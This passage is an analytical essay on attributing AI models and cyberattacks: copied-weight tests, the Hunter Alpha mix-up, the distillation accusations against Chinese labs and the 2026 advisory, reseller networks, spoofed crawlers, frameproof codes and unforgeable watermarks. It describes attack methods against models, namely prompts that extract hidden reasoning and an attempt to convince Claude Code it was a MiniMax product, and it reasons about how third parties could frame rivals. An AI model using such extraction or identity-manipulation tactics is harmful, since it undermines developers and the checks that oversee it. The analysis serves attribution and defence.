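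Reuse of Qwen's weights therefore explains the similarity better than coincidence does. It is harder to rule out that Huawei trained its own model but followed Qwen's design and methods very closely. Versions of Pangu saved early in training could help settle this, because a model trained from scratch begins with random weights.

A low score wouldn't have cleared Huawei either. *FNF* (2026) points out that a copier can rearrange or rescale a model's weights without changing its answers. For example, a copier could double one set of attention weights in a layer and halve another set that the model multiplies by the first. Doing this by different amounts in different layers would change the shape of the curves.

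Other ways of comparing weights can produce false matches. *FNF* also reports that CKA, a common measure, gives high scores even to clearly unrelated models. The risk grows when investigators search for a match among many models instead of testing one suspicion. If a method wrongly matches one unrelated pair in 1,000, comparing a new model with 3,000 unrelated ones will produce about three false matches. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists such chance matches among the problems researchers still need to study.

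Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error that a tool for detecting derived models can make. Their tool combines four kinds of evidence and shows each score next to the scores of unrelated models. It produced no false matches in 107 comparisons with models that weren't the parent. When it finds a match, it reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model.

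## Prime suspects in AI development

When a model is available only through an online service, outsiders cannot compare its weights with another model's the way Huawei's accusers did. Observers have to rely on its answers, its advertised features and their own expectations about who would have built it. In March 2026, those expectations led many developers to attribute a model to the wrong company.

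### Hunter Alpha

On 11 March a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Its developer was anonymous. Many people guessed it was an early version of V4, the next model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap V3 and R1 models had set off a worldwide fall in technology shares the year before.

Baptista (2026), in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, reported that the mystery chatbot described itself as Chinese and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. Its profile page listed a trillion parameters and room for a million tokens of text at once. Both figures matched what people expected of DeepSeek's V4, which Chinese media thought might come out as early as April. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the strongest clue was the way the model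 reasoned, because "reasoning style is hard to disguise".

Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, thought Hunter Alpha was probably not V4. He found that it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models and showed different architectural patterns. This was better evidence than the size or the date, which several Chinese developers could easily have shared. But a new DeepSeek model might also have differed from the old ones, so Ozkul was right to say only "likely".

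On 18 March, a week after the model appeared, the phone and car maker Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro. Luo Fuli, who runs the Xiaomi team, had worked at DeepSeek and helped build R1, according to The Standard. That might explain a similar style of reasoning, though nobody has shown that it does.

Most of the case against Ozkul's view came from prior suspicion of DeepSeek. Suppose the clues had a probability of 0.5 if DeepSeek had built the model and 0.3 if another Chinese company had. Someone who was 60% sure of DeepSeek beforehand should have ended up 71% sure, while someone who started at 20% should have reached only 29%. The developer was Xiaomi, so anyone who hadn't considered it could not have reached the right answer.

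Nothing published shows that Xiaomi wanted the confusion. Luo called the release a "quiet ambush" that the team hadn't planned, but the remark was about how quickly the industry had moved from chatbots to agents. Companies often test models anonymously to get unbiased feedback. In February another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had waited five days before confirming that the anonymous model Pony Alpha was its own. The DeepSeek rumour may have brought Hunter Alpha more users, but the model was also free, and much of its traffic came from coding tools and automated agents.

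The mistake lasted only a week because Xiaomi wanted the credit. A company that had done something wrong and seen DeepSeek blamed for it would have had no reason to come forward.

### What the American companies allege

DeepSeek is also a leading suspect in disputes over distillation. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The News quotes OpenAI as saying accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, treated an earlier accusation as settled. According to Taipei Times (2026), he said Chinese companies would keep distilling American models "just like when they ripped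 off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

Eleven days later Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company alleged that the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It described different evidence for each:

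- DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and data attached to the requests led to particular researchers.
- Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It also said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". But the statement contains no logs, internet addresses or account names, so outsiders can only judge whether the description is plausible.

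Deliberate framing is an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. A forger could have planted some of these clues, since anyone can read and imitate a public profile or a product plan. But framing Moonshot would have required running more than 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, and there are much cheaper ways to embarrass a competitor. It is more plausible that Anthropic counted some requests that belonged to other people.

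Anthropic, the accuser, also had an interest in the result. It supports limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and argued in the same statement that distillation strengthens the case for them. That interest is a reason to ask for the logs, though the accusation may still be true.

An accusation can lower a company's share price before anyone outside has tested it. In June, Anthropic told American senators and officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 accounts. Alibaba declined to comment, and its American shares fell by more than 3% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

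### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the accusations against each company. The table lists them alongside the number of exchanges Anthropic had already alleged.

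| Company | Anthropic's earlier figure | What the US agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024 to help train V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Used Claude and Gemini models to train M2 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen |
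| StepFun | None | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve Step 4 |
| Z.AI | None | Used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop reasoning |

The agencies also described methods such as bulk accounts, resellers that strip out identifying data, and prompts that get a model to write out its hidden reasoning. They said MiniMax had tried to persuade Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. MiniMax may have wanted answers that didn't mention Claude, since a model trained on those would be less likely to name Anthropic as its maker.

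The advisory is more detailed than the companies' statements, but it isn't fully independent of them. The claim that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours appears in both the advisory and Anthropic's February statement, as does the description of DeepSeek's prompts. If the agencies took these details from Anthropic, a reader who counts them twice will overestimate the evidence.

The timing of one charge is also puzzling. According to SecureWorld, the models that DeepSeek distilled for V3 and R1 included Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but DeepSeek had released the original V3 and R1 by January 2025, before any of those three came out. The charge could be about later versions, which DeepSeek continued to publish under the same names. But the agencies also claim that the famous $5.6 million training cost for V3 was misleading because it left out data obtained by distillation,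 and that claim needs evidence from 2024, which those three models can't provide.

The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a claim about awareness, not direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* went further and described the practice as tacitly encouraged by political leaders. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction or coordination in the advisory.

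### What the accused replied

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment, but the Chinese government did respond to the accusations. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance", and that the ministry urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers around the world, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

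China's commerce ministry had replied more fully in July. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration defended ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson replied that the accusation lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The statement named none of those companies, so the counter-accusation is even harder to check than the original.

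The ministry also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones. This argument has some force for Kimi K3. Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 in June because of US export controls, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about two weeks after access returned. Moonshot would have had little time to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. It could still have done so, because the later stages of training can be short and Fable 5 had been available before the controls.

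These replies deny the accusation and defend the conduct. Both positions can be sincere, since a government may believe its companies did nothing improper and that distillation is normal. But neither addresses the specific allegations about accounts, payments and researchers. The companies could address them, for instance by letting an independent auditor examine their training data.

### Many customers behind one address

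Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. People there buy it from resellers known as transfer stations. These pass customers' requests to Anthropic through servers abroad, so Anthropic sees the reseller's address instead of the customer's. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a large market whose customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists.

Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, saying it found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. As more requests share a route, it becomes harder to tell from the route who sent each one. Investigators can still use payment details and repeated prompts to separate a laboratory's traffic from a student's, but not with certainty, so totals such as 16 million exchanges will also be uncertain.

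A developer might also get Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests, because the reseller can keep a copy of everything that passes through its server. Uren (2026) writes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that resellers sell these records to Chinese model makers. Qian, whose profile of the market Uren draws on, more cautiously reports that Chinese developers say this happens in some cases, but that nobody has verified whether resellers do it systematically or who buys the records. She also found collections of Claude's reasoning, with no clear source, on Hugging Face, a public site for models and data.

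In July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Fox Business that the United States was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, as quoted by Asia Times. A real watermark would be good evidence that the training data included American models' outputs, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had used fraudulent accounts, bought a reseller's records or downloaded a public collection.

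Resellers can also cause the opposite mistake. Some charge for an expensive model and secretly send the request to a cheaper one. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services by researchers at CISPA in Germany. In the audit, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the real one scored about 84%. A customer who judged Google by those answers would be blaming it for another company's model.

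### How an unnamed company could benefit

No published evidence shows an AI company using the accusations against others as cover, so the discussion below is inference from the model of shared suspicion.

Suppose ten companies might be distilling an American model through the same resellers, and the American company at first suspects each of them equally, at 10%. Then a government advisory names six of them, and the American company raises its suspicion of each of those to 15%. The other four now share the remaining 10%, or 2.5% each. The traffic hasn't changed, but an unnamed company's chance of being blamed for it has fallen by three quarters, which gives it more reason to distil.

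The advisory's title names only "China-based" companies, which narrows the search further. An American or European developer that distilled a competitor's model through a Chinese reseller would look like one of those companies, and so could any customer whose requests were unusually numerous or repetitive.

News coverage can narrow the list again. Chan's report for the Associated Press named four of the six companies, leaving out MiniMax and StepFun. By Anthropic's February figures, MiniMax was responsible for nearly four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. The omission was probably for brevity, and exchanges are a crude measure of benefit, but a reader who remembers only DeepSeek has the wrong idea of which company was most active.

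So far, however, investigators seem to have kept looking after the first companies were named. Anthropic accused three companies in February and a fourth in June, and the agencies added two more in September. Anthropic's detection systems look for patterns in traffic, which should work even against a company that nobody suspects. That limits how much suspicion of others protects an unnamed company. Such a company benefits most when the traffic alone can't identify the customer and investigators have to rely on reputation.

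Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also find it hard to notice the mistake. The agencies advised American companies to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them, and SecureWorld warns that ordinary heavy users could get the same treatment. Customers who don't know they are suspected can't offer evidence to clear themselves.

### Crawlers with borrowed names

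Website owners can also blame AI companies for crawling that someone else did. AI companies collect training data and look up answers with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. A crawler normally identifies itself in a line of text called the user agent, which includes "GPTBot" for one of OpenAI's crawlers. Anyone can put that name in a request. A data collector that does so may get into sites that allow GPTBot, and if it overloads a site or ignores the owner's rules, the owner may blame OpenAI.

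The usual check compares the request's internet address with a list the company publishes. This catches crude impostors, but the lists change, and cloud services can reassign an address from one customer to another.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal promoted by the internet company Cloudflare, replaces the address check with a digital signature on each request. Websites check the signature against a key that the crawler's operator publishes, so an impostor who copies the crawler's name still can't produce a valid signature.

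Signing crawler requests protects a company's reputation only if the company signs all of them. If OpenAI signed half of its requests, an unsigned request in its name could be a forgery or one of its own. Even if a company signs every request that carries its name, that can't show that it never sends an anonymous crawler, because a company that wanted to avoid blame would leave out both the signature and the name.

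### Sabotage and the obvious rival

The stakes are higher if someone damages an AI project instead of copying it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states can use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from seeking AI dominance. The paper, by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

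The reasoning is that a state with far superior AI could threaten its rivals' survival, so they would try to stop it from getting that far. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, for instance by having hackers or insiders spoil a training run. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to race for dominance.

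A third party capable of covert sabotage could attack an American project and expect Washington to blame China, the main rival. The saboteur might be another state that wants the leader to slow down, or a group that opposes the project. This scenario is hypothetical, but it follows from the deterrence model.

The doctrine itself would make the mistake more likely. Suppose the United States finds clear signs of tampering in ten projects, eight sabotaged by China and two by a third party. If Washington judges correctly, 20% of its suspicion falls on the third party. If China then announces that it will sabotage dangerous projects, and Washington therefore expects 18 Chinese attacks for every two by the third party, that share falls to 10%, even though the third party hasn't changed its methods.

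If Washington wrongly blamed China for an attack, it might retaliate. China would see the retaliation as unprovoked and respond in turn. A third party that wanted both countries to fall behind in AI would benefit from the damage to each.

Sabotage by a third party can also weaken deterrence, even if nobody retaliates. Suppose that racing for dominance raises a state's risk of sabotage by its rival from 0 to 0.6, which gives it a substantial reason to hold back. If a third party sabotages 30% of projects whether or not the state is racing, the state's total risk is 0.3 if it holds back and 0.72 if it races (1 − 0.7 × 0.4). Holding back now reduces the risk by only 0.42 instead of 0.6. If the state blames its rival for every attack, it may conclude that holding back has no benefit.

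This has practical limits. Secretly spoiling a well-guarded training run takes skill and access that few outsiders have, and open attacks are easier to trace. Many runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so investigators might never look for a culprit. That would protect the saboteur, but the rival would not be blamed either.

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project as a deterrent also has a reason to reveal itself. The rival won't be deterred from racing if it mistakes the sabotage for a software bug or can't guess who was responsible. If China sabotaged a US project as a warning, it would have reason to tell Washington, at least privately. Silence after a discovered attack is therefore some evidence that a third party was responsible, though China might also stay silent if it only wanted to delay the project.

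## Evidence that is hard to forge and how far to act on it

A clue counts against a suspect only to the extent that the suspect's enemies would find it hard to fake. A guilty party leaves its usual traces without trying, but if a rival can easily leave the same traces, they do little to show which of the two was responsible, however distinctive they look.

Whether a clue is worth forging depends on how the cost compares with the forger's gain. Suppose B would pay $1 million to have A punished, and planting a clue raises the chance of that by 30 percentage points. B then gains by planting it if that costs less than $300,000. Copying the header in Olympic Destroyer cost almost nothing, whereas collecting enough outputs to copy a large language model's signature might have cost more than $16 million. The limit also depends on how much the defender trusts the clue. If planting it raised the chance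 of punishment by 60 points, B would gain at any cost below $600,000, so evidence needs to be harder to forge when people rely on it more.

Forging a clue takes skill and access, and it risks exposure. It is harder and riskier when the clue has to agree with other evidence, because the forger then has to change that evidence too. The Olympic Destroyer attackers left the other evidence unchanged, and the contradiction exposed the forgery.

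### Four kinds of evidence and their prices

Evidence of a hacking group's public habits, such as its favourite tools and working hours, is easy to collect, and outsiders can check the reasoning based on it. Publishing a habit helps other victims recognise the group, but also makes the habit easier to copy.

A secret indicator is a trait that investigators have noticed but not published, such as an odd mistake that a group repeats in its code. A mimic who works from published descriptions won't know to copy it. But investigators can't use it to convince a doubtful public without also revealing it to mimics, just as SPRINT's image test loses most of its protection once attackers learn the secret values. Secrecy also fails when a mimic uses the group's actual tools. Turla used genuine Iranian tools, which would have included any secret indicators in them.

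Signed records are open and hard to forge, but they only exist if somebody signs them. Hackers don't sign their attacks, so signatures mostly help honest parties show what they made.

Evidence from inside the culprit's organisation includes intercepted messages, informants' accounts and records of what staff typed. To forge it, a rival has to get into the organisation or deceive the people spying on it. That is usually difficult, though Turla had this kind of access to the Iranian group. Collecting such evidence can take years, and revealing it may expose an informant. If investigators keep it secret, outsiders can't check it, so the accuser may find it easy to invent.

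### Marks that even the accuser can't forge

Cryptographers have a stricter standard, non-frameability, which means that nobody, including the accuser, can produce valid evidence against an innocent party. Some of the early work on it concerned piracy. A seller of films or software can give each buyer a slightly different copy, then trace a pirated copy to its original buyer. Cryptographers call this deliberate marking fingerprinting.

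Buyers who compare their copies can find and change the parts of their marks that differ. Boneh and Shaw (1995), in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, studied how to choose marks that withstand this. A group of buyers could, for example, turn their own marks into somebody else's, which a frameproof code prevents.

Blackburn (2003), in *Frameproof Codes*, gives a definition based on "descendants". A string is a descendant of a group's marks if, in every position, it agrees with the mark of at least one member. A code protects against groups of up to c buyers if no such group has a descendant that is an outsider's mark. Here are two codes for three buyers:

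| Buyer | Code that allows framing | Frameproof code |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 01 | 100 |
| Ben | 10 | 010 |
| Carla | 11 | 001 |

With the code on the left, Ana and Ben can frame Carla by combining the first digit of Ben's copy with the second digit of Ana's to get 11. With the code on the right, they would need a 1 in the third position to frame her. Both of their copies have a 0 there, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the position is part of the mark. For the same reason, no two of the three can frame the third.

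Ana and Ben can still make 000, which belongs to nobody. Stopping this removal takes a stronger code that can trace at least one member of the colluding group. The frameproof code above also needs one position per buyer, but much shorter codes are possible if the designer assumes a limit on the size of the colluding group.

None of this protects Carla from the seller, who knows her mark and can make a copy that contains it. Pfitzmann and Waidner (1997), in *Anonymous Fingerprinting*, explain that a seller in this position can't convince a third party of a buyer's guilt, because the seller could have made up everything in the pirated copy. Pfitzmann and Schunter had introduced a solution in 1996, called asymmetric fingerprinting. In the later version for anonymous buyers, it works roughly as follows:

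1. The buyer signs a description of the purchase with her own secret key.
2. She sends the signature to the seller in a locked form, with a proof that it is valid.
3. The two run a procedure that puts the signature into her copy without letting the seller see the result.
4. If the seller later finds a pirated copy, it extracts the signature and shows it to a judge.

The seller couldn't have made the signature, so it must have come from the buyer's copy. Pfitzmann and Waidner's definition requires that an honest judge never find a buyer guilty who follows the procedure and keeps its results secret, whatever anyone else does. Even if other people obtain some of her copies, they can't use them to convict her over a different purchase. This protection makes the schemes complex, and Pfitzmann and Waidner regarded their constructions mainly as proof that such schemes can exist.

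### Which AI marks have such a guarantee

Most watermark designers promise only that the detector will rarely flag text written independently of the secret key. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, consider this promise too narrow because so many people now come into contact with watermarked text. The promise doesn't protect against a forger who collects a model's outputs and learns from them.

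Some earlier watermarks resisted forgery. The model signed one block of text and hid the signature in the wording of the next block. A forger couldn't sign new text without the key, but changing a single bit of the signed block invalidated the signature, so the mark was very easy to remove.

Song and Shahabi guessed that a more tolerant kind of signature was possible. Two months later, *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) showed how to build one. The method signs a short summary of each block, which lets a checker tell whether another text is close to the original. The mark survives if someone replaces a limited share of the text's symbols. Text that is far from everything the model wrote fails the check, even if the forger has seen many marked texts. In the public version, anyone, including the accuser, can check the mark without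 being able to forge it.

"Close" here means that few symbols have changed, so a forger who reverses the meaning of a genuine text by swapping a few words may still pass. As a partial remedy, Lin and colleagues offer a way to reconstruct nearly all of the original from the edited version. A reader could then see that somebody had changed the model's description of a person from "problem-solver" to "troublemaker". The guarantee also doesn't cover the last block, or edits that add or delete symbols. Lin and colleagues proved the guarantee mathematically but didn't test it on a working chatbot.

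The table compares this watermark with other ways of tying content or a model to its source.

| Mark or test | Protection against framing |
|---|---|
| Green-list watermarks and SynthID | No guarantee, and researchers have forged both |
| Earlier signature-based watermarks | Proven, but a tiny edit can remove the mark |
| Lin and colleagues' watermark | Proven for text unlike anything the model wrote |
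| C2PA provenance records | Forging a signature isn't feasible, but a device may sign a false record |
| SPRINT image fingerprints | Good test results while the key stays secret |
| Signature in a language model's probabilities | Expensive to copy, but anyone who has the ellipse can forge it |
| Tests for copied models | No guarantee, and an accuser can design a test that innocent models fail |

A similar guarantee is harder to achieve for image watermarks because a checker has to decide whether two pictures look alike. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier attempt that used neural networks to reduce each picture to a short list of numbers. Its designers could easily make pictures that looked different but had similar numbers, which would let a forger reuse a genuine signature. Lin and colleagues' type of summary could avoid this, but existing versions compare pixels instead of appearance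 and may be too slow to use.

Lin and colleagues also suggest that their mark could provide strong evidence of distillation, but it would probably reveal little of it. A model trained on signed text can't sign new text, so the mark would appear only where the model repeated the signed text almost word for word. Ordinary watermarks are better at revealing distillation because other models can learn them.

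These marks point to a developer or a model, not to the person who used it. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, built fingerprinting codes into a text watermark. If several users combine their outputs into one text, the developer can trace it to at least one of them. But the developer holds the key and could put any customer's mark into a text, just as the seller could frame Carla.

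### Stolen keys

A stolen key defeats all of these guarantees. Lin and colleagues' watermark traces text to a key, and whoever has the key can sign. Pfitzmann and Waidner's guarantee holds only if the buyer keeps her copy secret, and they note that a real trial would have to consider whether somebody had stolen it. The victim of a theft may be worse off than someone framed with weak evidence, because judges have good reason to trust the mark. A guilty party can also falsely claim that its key was stolen, or leak the key on purpose to make that claim look true. Using a separate key for each product or purchase limits the damage, because someone who steals one key can forge evidence only for that product or purchase.

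### Clues that a forger can plant together

Investigators rarely have evidence with a mathematical guarantee, so they combine weaker clues. Suppose each of three independent clues appears with probability 0.6 if A is guilty and 0.1 if B is. All three appear with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 if A is guilty and 0.1³ = 0.001 if B is, so together they favour A by 216 to 1. With equal priors, the probability that A is guilty is 0.995.

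Now suppose there is a 10% chance that B plants all three clues together. The probability of finding them if B is guilty rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009. The clues now favour A by only about 2 to 1, and the probability that A is guilty falls to 0.68. The clues are no longer independent, because one decision by B can produce them all. To be 95% sure of A's guilt, investigators would have to believe that the chance of B planting them was at most about 1%.

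Finding more clues that B could have planted lowers the probability that A is guilty. It drops to 0.56 if there are four such clues and investigators find them all, and to 0.44 if there are five. A guilty A would leave all five only 8% of the time, while a forger would leave all five every time. A complete set of clues can therefore be a reason to suspect forgery.

By contrast, finding a fourth clue that B can't plant raises the probability of A's guilt from 0.68 to 0.93, if that clue also appears with probability 0.6 if A is guilty and 0.1 if B is. One payment record from a bank that the forger can't reach may be stronger evidence than several more clues from the same infected computer.

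### Committing to a response in advance

In the basic deterrence model from 2020, the defender decides whom to punish after seeing the evidence. Baliga and colleagues also study a defender that can commit to a policy beforehand, for instance through a military doctrine that penalizes commanders who depart from it. They find that under the best such policy, no attacker attacks more often than without commitment, and some may attack less. The best policy doesn't always involve punishing more after every signal.

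The example has one attacker, with an even chance of getting an opportunity to attack. Its gain from attacking is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1, on a scale where its loss from punishment is 1.

| Signal | Probability if nobody attacks | Probability after an attack | Punishment without commitment | Punishment with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1/2 | 1/6 | Never | Never |
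| Weak | 1/3 | 1/3 | Half the time | Never |
| Strong | 1/6 | 1/2 | Half the time | Three quarters of the time |

The weak signal is equally likely whether or not there was an attack, so punishing after it doesn't deter anyone. Without commitment, the defender still punishes after it half the time, because attacks are so common that the attacker is 50% likely to be guilty. Attacking adds only (1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2 = 0.17 to the risk of punishment, so the attacker attacks at every opportunity.

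With commitment, the defender ignores the weak signal and relies on the strong one. An attack then raises the risk by (1/2 − 1/6) × 3/4 = 0.25, which is just enough to stop the attacker when its gain is low. This halves the number of attacks.

An extra threat is useful only if it changes somebody's decision, so the best target is not necessarily the most aggressive actor. Suppose a threat would prevent 2 of C's 90 attacks if directed at C, or 15 of D's 40 if directed at D. The defender should threaten D, even though C attacks more often. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, call actors like D the most "deterrable". Their attacks are easy to attribute, perhaps because nobody imitates them, or they are especially sensitive to retaliation. According to the essay, deterring them also helps to deter everyone else. The model with commitment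 doesn't guarantee this, because changes in the defender's own policy can offset the effect.

Baliga and colleagues derive the commitment results without a mimic, which is an important omission because forgers can also learn from a published policy which clue to plant. They discuss Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory, and object that a server's location is weak evidence. It is also easy to forge, since under such a rule a mimic could frame a country by hijacking a computer there. A defender should commit to acting on a signal only if the signal would still be informative once forgers knew about the policy.

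### Waiting for better evidence

Withholding punishment is most justified when a mimic could have planted all the evidence. In the three-clue example, suppose the defender waits and punishes A only if the fourth clue, which B can't plant, also turns up. If B planted the other three, the fourth appears by coincidence only 10% of the time, so waiting cuts B's chance of getting A punished by 90%.

The objection is that delay rewards forgers. B escapes punishment while the defender waits, which may be all it wanted. A also benefits when it is guilty. The fourth clue appears in only 60% of A's attacks, so waiting for it cuts A's risk of punishment by 40% once A has left the first three.

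Tougher punishment can make up for this second loss. If the penalty were two thirds larger when the fourth clue appeared, A's expected loss would be the same as before (0.6 × 5/3 = 1). B's expected gain from framing A would still be 83% lower than if the defender had acted at once. This fits the essay's advice to retaliate more after clear attacks and hold back after ambiguous ones. But tougher punishment doesn't help to catch B, and a large enough penalty may not be available or just.

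Waiting for near certainty can also weaken deterrence. In another of Baliga and colleagues' examples, the United States learns to recognise a snippet of code that appears in a quarter of North Korean attacks and never appears otherwise. When the snippet is missing, American officials now think a false alarm is more likely, so they are less willing to retaliate. North Korea therefore attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

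A rule against acting on any evidence that could be forged would be worse still, because it would rule out nearly all evidence. A guilty party could also leave clumsy clues against itself and then claim it was framed. Defenders need to estimate how likely forgery was in each case by asking who had the access, skill and motive to do it.

In the model, a defender that can punish mildly when the evidence is weak may do so in cases where it would otherwise have punished severely, and attackers then have less to fear. The mild option is most useful in cases where the defender would otherwise do nothing.

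Many responses don't depend on knowing the culprit. A victim can repair its systems, block a hijacked server, revoke a stolen key and warn others. An AI company can suspend an account for a few days while it checks its records, and restore it if the suspicion was wrong. A missile strike or a prison sentence is harder to undo, and should need much stronger evidence. Punishment can also come later. Prosecutors charged the GRU officers over Olympic Destroyer more than two years after the attack, although none of them has stood trial.
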